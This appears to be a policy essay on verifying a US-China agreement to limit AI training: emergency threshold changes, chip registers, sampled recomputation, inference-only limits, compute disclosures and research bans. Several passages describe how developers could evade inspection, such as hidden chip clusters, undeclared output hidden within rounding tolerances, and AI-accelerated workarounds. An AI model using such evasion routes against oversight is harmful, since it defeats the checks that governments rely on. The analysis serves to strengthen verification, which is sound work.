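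None of these safeguards deals with the shifting definition of a violation. The simplest remedy is to judge a run by the limit in force when the developer declared it, and to make routine changes only on fixed dates. Developers would then hurry to declare runs before each date, so the old limit would have to stop applying to those runs after a few months. In Daley's reference case, the two governments agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. They could also agree that no state may use force over a breach of a limit the council hasn't yet approved.

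Together, these drawbacks suggest that the secretariat should have full control over equipment and conversion factors, and an emergency power to lower training thresholds within a range that legislatures have ratified. It should also be able to stop collecting data immediately if the data reveal too much, provided inspectors have another way to check the same activity. It should need states' consent for new kinds of access.

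Emergency changes to research limits should also require states' consent. Under the MIRI draft, states must stop people from publishing or teaching banned research, so a director-general who changed the limits could make a scientist's current work illegal overnight. No court has clearly ruled on whether the Constitution allows even the old American rule that treats nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment someone creates it. Scher and colleagues include research limits because a discovery could sharply reduce the computation that a dangerous model needs. That danger is real, but a 30-day ban would do little about it, because a discovery stays public once it is published.

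### A veto for each rival

An emergency power is most useful when a limit has to be lowered quickly, which is also when one government is most likely to object. Suppose American companies have five training runs under way between the old threshold and a proposed new one, and Chinese companies have none. The United States could block the change without casting a veto or explaining itself, because the draft treats 30 days of silence as refusal. Under tacit acceptance, silence would count as consent, so the United States would have to object openly to stop the change.

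Under the MIRI draft, Washington and Beijing appoint the director-general by consensus for four years, and both must agree to a second term. A director-general who wanted to stay in office would hesitate to announce a change that either government opposed. The secretariat would probably consult both governments first and act only when both were willing. The emergency power would then save a few weeks of paperwork but would not overcome a disagreement between them.

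The draft is also unclear about the first 30 days. It keeps emergency changes in effect for that time, but elsewhere it lets any council member veto the secretariat's decisions, with no exception for emergencies. If a member could use that veto on the first day, the director-general would have no independent power. Negotiators would have to specify whether the veto applies during those 30 days.

Even a change that lasted only 30 days could be useful. It could pause a dangerous run while the governments talked, and if one government refused to extend it, the other side would learn something. An agreement like Daley's exists to give warning, so that information is part of its purpose. But the refusal would be ambiguous, because a government might refuse to protect an unrelated secret, as Coe and Vaynman believe Iraq did.

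The obvious alternative is to remove the veto, as the book's treaty does. That would make the emergency power effective, but the two leading AI powers would have to let other states set limits on their most valuable technology. Scher and colleagues moved in the opposite direction in the November draft, arguing that decision-making should reflect the actual distribution of power. They also expect a small council to be more flexible, because fewer states have to agree to a change. That is true when the two rivals want the same thing, but a council of two has nobody to break a tie when they disagree.

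Negotiators could instead reverse the default for small changes. A reduction of up to threefold, within the ratified range, would stay in force for 180 days unless both governments voted to cancel it. One government couldn't end it alone, but it would know the cut's maximum size and duration. Larger changes would still lapse after 30 days without approval. The director-general would also need a single, longer term, so that neither government could punish an unwelcome decision by blocking reappointment.

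States should be asked at the start to let the secretariat make limited changes without their further consent. According to New Books Network's summary, *Enemies in Agreement*, a 2026 book by Vaynman, argues that domestic political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make arms control between adversaries possible. If so, the conditions that lead two rivals to sign may not last. A government that grants this limited power while those conditions hold might refuse the same changes if asked to approve them one at a time a few years later.

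## Can verification be designed to need fewer revisions?

Negotiators would have less to argue about if an inspectorate's methods rarely needed changing. Some proposed methods should outlast several generations of chips and algorithms, because inspectors would count physical objects or check work regardless of how the developer did it. Other proposals would have states agree to future changes in advance, or would slow the research that makes verification methods obsolete.

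### Counting the chips

A chip register goes out of date slowly because each entry describes a physical object by its type, serial number and location. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center, and production would stop at any factory where they couldn't do this. A broken chip would stay on the register until the secretariat certified its destruction. None of these rules refers to a number format or a training method. When a new chip went on sale, the secretariat would only have to work out how many H100s it equals. A developer who spread a training run over 20 sites would still have to obtain the chips.

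Better algorithms are a bigger problem for a fixed limit. If efficiency triples each year, a registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year and to a single H100 after two and a half. If this continued, Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They aren't sure that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

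The other weakness is that some chips may never be registered. Clymer (2026), in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, notes that intelligence agencies have estimated hidden stocks of weapons, such as tanks and warheads, with a median error of about 15%. Clymer thinks chips will be easier to count, but he thinks a state might still divert 5% of its computing power to secret sites without anyone being sure it had.

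Inspection also takes a lot of labor. The draft gives inspectors continuing access to the chips and suggests that they should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. But a register doesn't show what a chip is computing, so inspectors would have to check that too unless the chips were switched off. David (in Somerville) (2026), a forum writer who disclaims expertise, argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause in training today would probably require shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the tools for checking active chips aren't ready. Methods for inspecting idle chips would hardly ever need revising, but no one could use the chips.

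### Rerunning a sample of the work

To check active chips, inspectors could rerun part of the work that a developer has declared and see whether they get the same result. This is called sampled recomputation. In outline, it works like this:

1. The developer declares which program is running, such as a particular model.
2. Devices on the data center's cables compute a hash of everything that goes in or out. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the data.
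3. Later, inspectors pick some of the hashes at random, and the developer has to supply the original data behind them.
4. A secure facility runs the declared program again on the same inputs.
5. Inspectors compare the new outputs with the recorded ones, and investigate any difference too large to be a rounding error.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for the second step. They also show how few records inspectors need to check. If a fraction p of the records is false, then k random checks will find at least one false record with probability

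1 − (1 − p)^k.

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of catching a developer who misreports 0.1% of the records. The number of checks doesn't depend on the amount of traffic, so it can stay the same as data centers grow. But if traffic grows a hundredfold, misreporting 0.1% of it hides a hundred times as much data, so inspectors might later want to catch smaller fractions.

Recomputation should cope well with new model designs, since a new design is just another program to rerun. It can also cover training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method for both inference and fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The checker reruns selected blocks of the computation and accepts results that differ by no more than the normal variation between machines.

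New chips cause somewhat more work, because inspectors need hardware that behaves like the developer's. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their energy measurements on three more A100s of the same model, the results agreed within a few percent, so an inspectorate could probably manage with a few samples of each new chip. Kimpson and colleagues also calculate that rerunning declared work, instead of relying on a power meter alone, lowers the upper bound on hidden computing by about 70%.

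The main technical weakness is the allowance for rounding errors, because undeclared output can hide inside it. In the prototypes Clymer reviewed, about 1% of the output could differ without arousing suspicion. Clymer wants that figure below 0.01% before relying on recomputation to slow training. Nobody had demonstrated this when Clymer first wrote the essay, but according to a later note added to it, recomputation is probably workable and some prototypes may be only months away.

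Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two practical efforts. Amodo, an engineering company, is building a pilot recomputation system on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification tools and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies benefit if the field succeeds, so the published failures will be more informative than the companies' own optimistic claims.

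Recomputation can show that a developer ran the declared program, but somebody still has to decide whether the agreement allows that program. That judgment will need revising as training methods change, even if the taps and hashes stay the same.

Governments will care most about the risk to secrecy, because whoever reruns a model needs a copy of it. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, inspectors receive only hashes, and the original data go to a facility that is supposed to check them without revealing them. Simple optical splitters let each side see what the other receives, so the two states don't have to agree on a chip they both trust. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Developers would also have to store the original data for as long as the agreement required.

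With a cryptographic proof, a developer might not have to hand over its model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports work on proofs that a particular model produced a particular response, and suggests that they could help verify limits on AI development. These proofs are only as reliable as the mathematics behind them, but a developer could replace the software that produces them, which it could not do with a key fused into a chip.

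### Allowing only approved models to run

An agreement could go further and prohibit all training on monitored chips, so that they could only run models from an approved list. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, calls this inference-only verification. Such an agreement would have no compute threshold to keep lowering. It would also fail safely, because if governments couldn't agree on an update to the list, developers would have to keep using old models, whereas an outdated threshold lets them train more dangerous ones.

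Inspectors could enforce the list partly by recomputation and partly by restricting communication. During training, servers exchange large updates to the model, but during inference they mostly exchange text. Clymer estimates that a rack of about 100 H100-equivalents receives 20 kilobytes of text a second, while the fastest cables between racks carry about 400 gigabytes a second. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second would not interfere with ordinary chatbots but would cut the maximum traffic by a factor of about four million. At that speed, even a small 3-gigabyte model would take more than eight hours to load. If inspectors also had the memory erased every few minutes, a developer could never finish loading an unapproved model of that size.

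A communication limit can go out of date because approved uses may change or because training may come to need less communication. Clymer's figure assumes that models don't need to stream video, and inspectors would have to raise the limit if models did. Reinforcement learning already consists largely of inference, so a state could try to run the inference on declared machines and the rest of the training on a small hidden cluster. Clymer therefore thinks that the existing prototypes would hardly slow training and that governments would need at least one stricter measure. The options include frequent memory erasure, more exact recomputation, and proof that approved work accounts for more than 95% of a data center's computation or memory.

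Clymer guesses that governments would need about a year to install these stricter measures, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way around them, unless AI was speeding up their research. That leaves no margin, because developers who began looking for a workaround when installation began might have one ready the day the measures took effect. Clymer treats the measures as a stopgap. By the end of the agreement's first year, governments would have been working on verification for two years and might have better security features inside the chips. So even this plan includes a major revision almost immediately. Clymer writes that "all bets are off" if the agreement begins while AI systems are rapidly improving their own algorithms.

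Lui, writing on December 1, 2026, warns against putting all or most technical and political bets on inference-only verification. Lui contrasts it with checking that training stays within agreed limits, which is harder but lets some training continue. That difference could decide whether governments join. Daley's agreement would let both countries keep building, so inspectors who could verify only inference couldn't check the training runs it covers. States that began with a complete ban on training and later wanted to resume it would also need a whole new set of methods, and this could be the slowest revision of all if nobody had developed them in the meantime.

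An approved list can't be enforced for every existing model. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released many of them publicly, and people can run copies on machines too small to register. Instead of trying to control every copy, the draft treaty bans more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on any model that predates it.

### Limits that tighten by themselves

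States that want to permit some training could agree at the start on how the compute threshold will fall. A treaty might divide it by a factor r every year without another vote. The safety margin m would then shrink by a factor of g/r a year, instead of by the full yearly gain in efficiency, g, and the limit would last

T = ln(m) / ln(g/r)

years. If r is at least as large as g, steady progress never uses up the margin. The table shows the result for a tenfold margin.

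| Agreed change to the threshold | g = 2.1 | g = 3 | g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 years | 2.1 years | 10 months |
| Halve it every year | 47 years | 5.7 years | 1.1 years |
| Cut it to a third every year | No expiry | No expiry | 1.4 years |

A schedule works very well if progress is steady and negotiators estimate the rate about right. It helps little at sixteenfold progress, and it can't account for a sudden jump in advance. Even after a jump as large as the transformer's, a schedule that matched ordinary progress would preserve whatever margin remained.

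States could also use a formula that lowered the threshold faster when algorithms were measured to be improving faster. But they would then argue about the measurements, because companies keep the best data on their own progress secret, and a government that disliked the next cut could dispute the estimated rate of improvement without openly opposing the treaty. A fixed schedule is cruder but gives states less to dispute.

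The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a conditional version. Governments would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources to other work, such as applying existing AI. This avoids restricting anyone before the danger appears, but it depends on somebody recognizing the danger in time.

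A schedule of cuts affects more people every year, beginning with a few large laboratories and eventually reaching ordinary users. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the computation needed for several harmful uses of small AI models with that needed for ordinary work, including protein research and transcribing customer service calls. Every ordinary task needed more than any of the harmful ones. The MIRI draft is mainly about other dangers, but the result suggests that a threshold low enough to stop the misuse of small models would also stop a great deal of legitimate business. Governments would probably suspend a schedule before it got that far.

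### Reporting how companies use their computing power

A limit on the size of a training run does not cover the experiments that produce better algorithms. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published proposals for limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to making AI more capable. Companies would first have to report how they use their computing power, and outside auditors would check the reports. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any plan for slowing AI needs such reports, since a company could otherwise use unmonitored chips to break the rules.

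Dean and Larsen set out the procedure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). A company logs every job on its chips, with the chip type, the hours used and the person responsible. It converts the hours into a common unit, and then AI systems and staff sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group. In one of their examples, capabilities research takes 64% of the computing power and serving customers takes 19%.

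Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version could verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6% even under that pressure. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%, or two-fifths more than it reported.

A percentage needs no adjustment when a company buys faster chips, but its effect changes. If a company's total computing power triples in a year, 15% of the new total is 45% of the old one. Other parts of the system would need to be redefined regularly, starting with the conversion ratios for new chips. Deciding what counts as capabilities research is much harder, and Dean and Larsen concede that they have no precise definition. A project to make a model follow instructions more reliably, for example,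 might make it both safer and more useful. Their rule counts any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but auditors would have to keep applying it to kinds of work that didn't exist when states agreed on it. Two rival states could end up disputing every ruling over which country's companies it hurt.

In a shorter post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They published the proposal quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they aren't very confident in any of its details. They think a year is probably too little, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

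### Slowing the research itself

All these methods would last longer if algorithms improved more slowly. At g = 1.5, a tenfold margin would last 5.7 years, as long as it would at g = 3 if states halved the threshold every year. At g = 1.2, it would last 12.6 years. This is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training.

Under the draft, the secretariat would keep a list of approved techniques, and any training run above 10^22 FLOP could use only those. The list would include model designs, training algorithms and ways of producing data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check the code and approve the run in writing before it started. A technique that wasn't on the list would also be evidence of banned research. States would rely on intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers to find such research directly. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because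 only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

The list of techniques fails safely, like a list of approved models, because nobody may use a new technique until the secretariat adds it. Research limits could also prevent the sudden jumps that a schedule can't handle, and the new approaches that might need far fewer chips. Lifland gives another reason to slow research as well as training. If states delay only the training runs, unused improvements pile up, and AI could advance suddenly when the runs resume. Other countries could also steal the improvements in the meantime.

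But enforcement is much weaker than for chips, because ideas have no serial numbers and don't show up in satellite images. Researchers can test many ideas on computers too small to register. The list also leaves out methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as better prompting, so those could keep improving. And the estimate of how many people the inspectors must watch depends on people doing the research. METR has already attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI. If AI systems can do the work with only a few people supervising them, interviewing other researchers won't reveal it.

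Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a handful of people could end up controlling superintelligence. This argument will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is likely and close. Others would see a definite loss of scientific freedom, and of any benefits of the banned research, in exchange for protection against an uncertain danger. Scher and colleagues try to limit the loss by exempting narrow uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Research limits would be out of proportion for an agreement like Daley's, which is only meant to give warning.

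### Would AI help the inspectors as much as the developers?

If AI helps developers get around the rules faster, it might also help inspectors keep up. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that the gap between what AI can do and what anyone can check is instead widening. He has a stake in the argument, since he runs an AI company and wants governments to support public, standardized testing tools. But there are good reasons to expect AI to help inspectors less than it helps developers.

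AI can speed up the thinking and programming in a revision, such as noticing a suspicious pattern in the logs or designing a new test. It can't do much to speed up manufacturing a device, installing it in hundreds of data centers or getting two governments to agree. But a developer looking for a workaround may only need to do research. Suppose a replacement method takes four months to design and eight to manufacture and install, and a workaround takes a year of research. If AI triples the speed of design and research, the replacement still takes more than nine months, but the workaround takes only four.

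Access to the best models also matters, because developers can use their strongest systems before anyone else. Neither government would want to rely on a verdict from an AI system its rival built, but this is less of a problem when both sides can check the result themselves. Taylor mentions mathematical results from an OpenAI system that came with independently checkable proofs. Inspectors could similarly check a cryptographic proof or rerun a computation.

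Inspectors would benefit most from using AI before they install verification devices. They could have models search for workarounds while a device is still a prototype, much as Lucid Computing's testers do now, and fix the design before paying to put it in every data center. States could also require developers to give the secretariat their newest models, so that it could search for weaknesses at least as well as the developers can.
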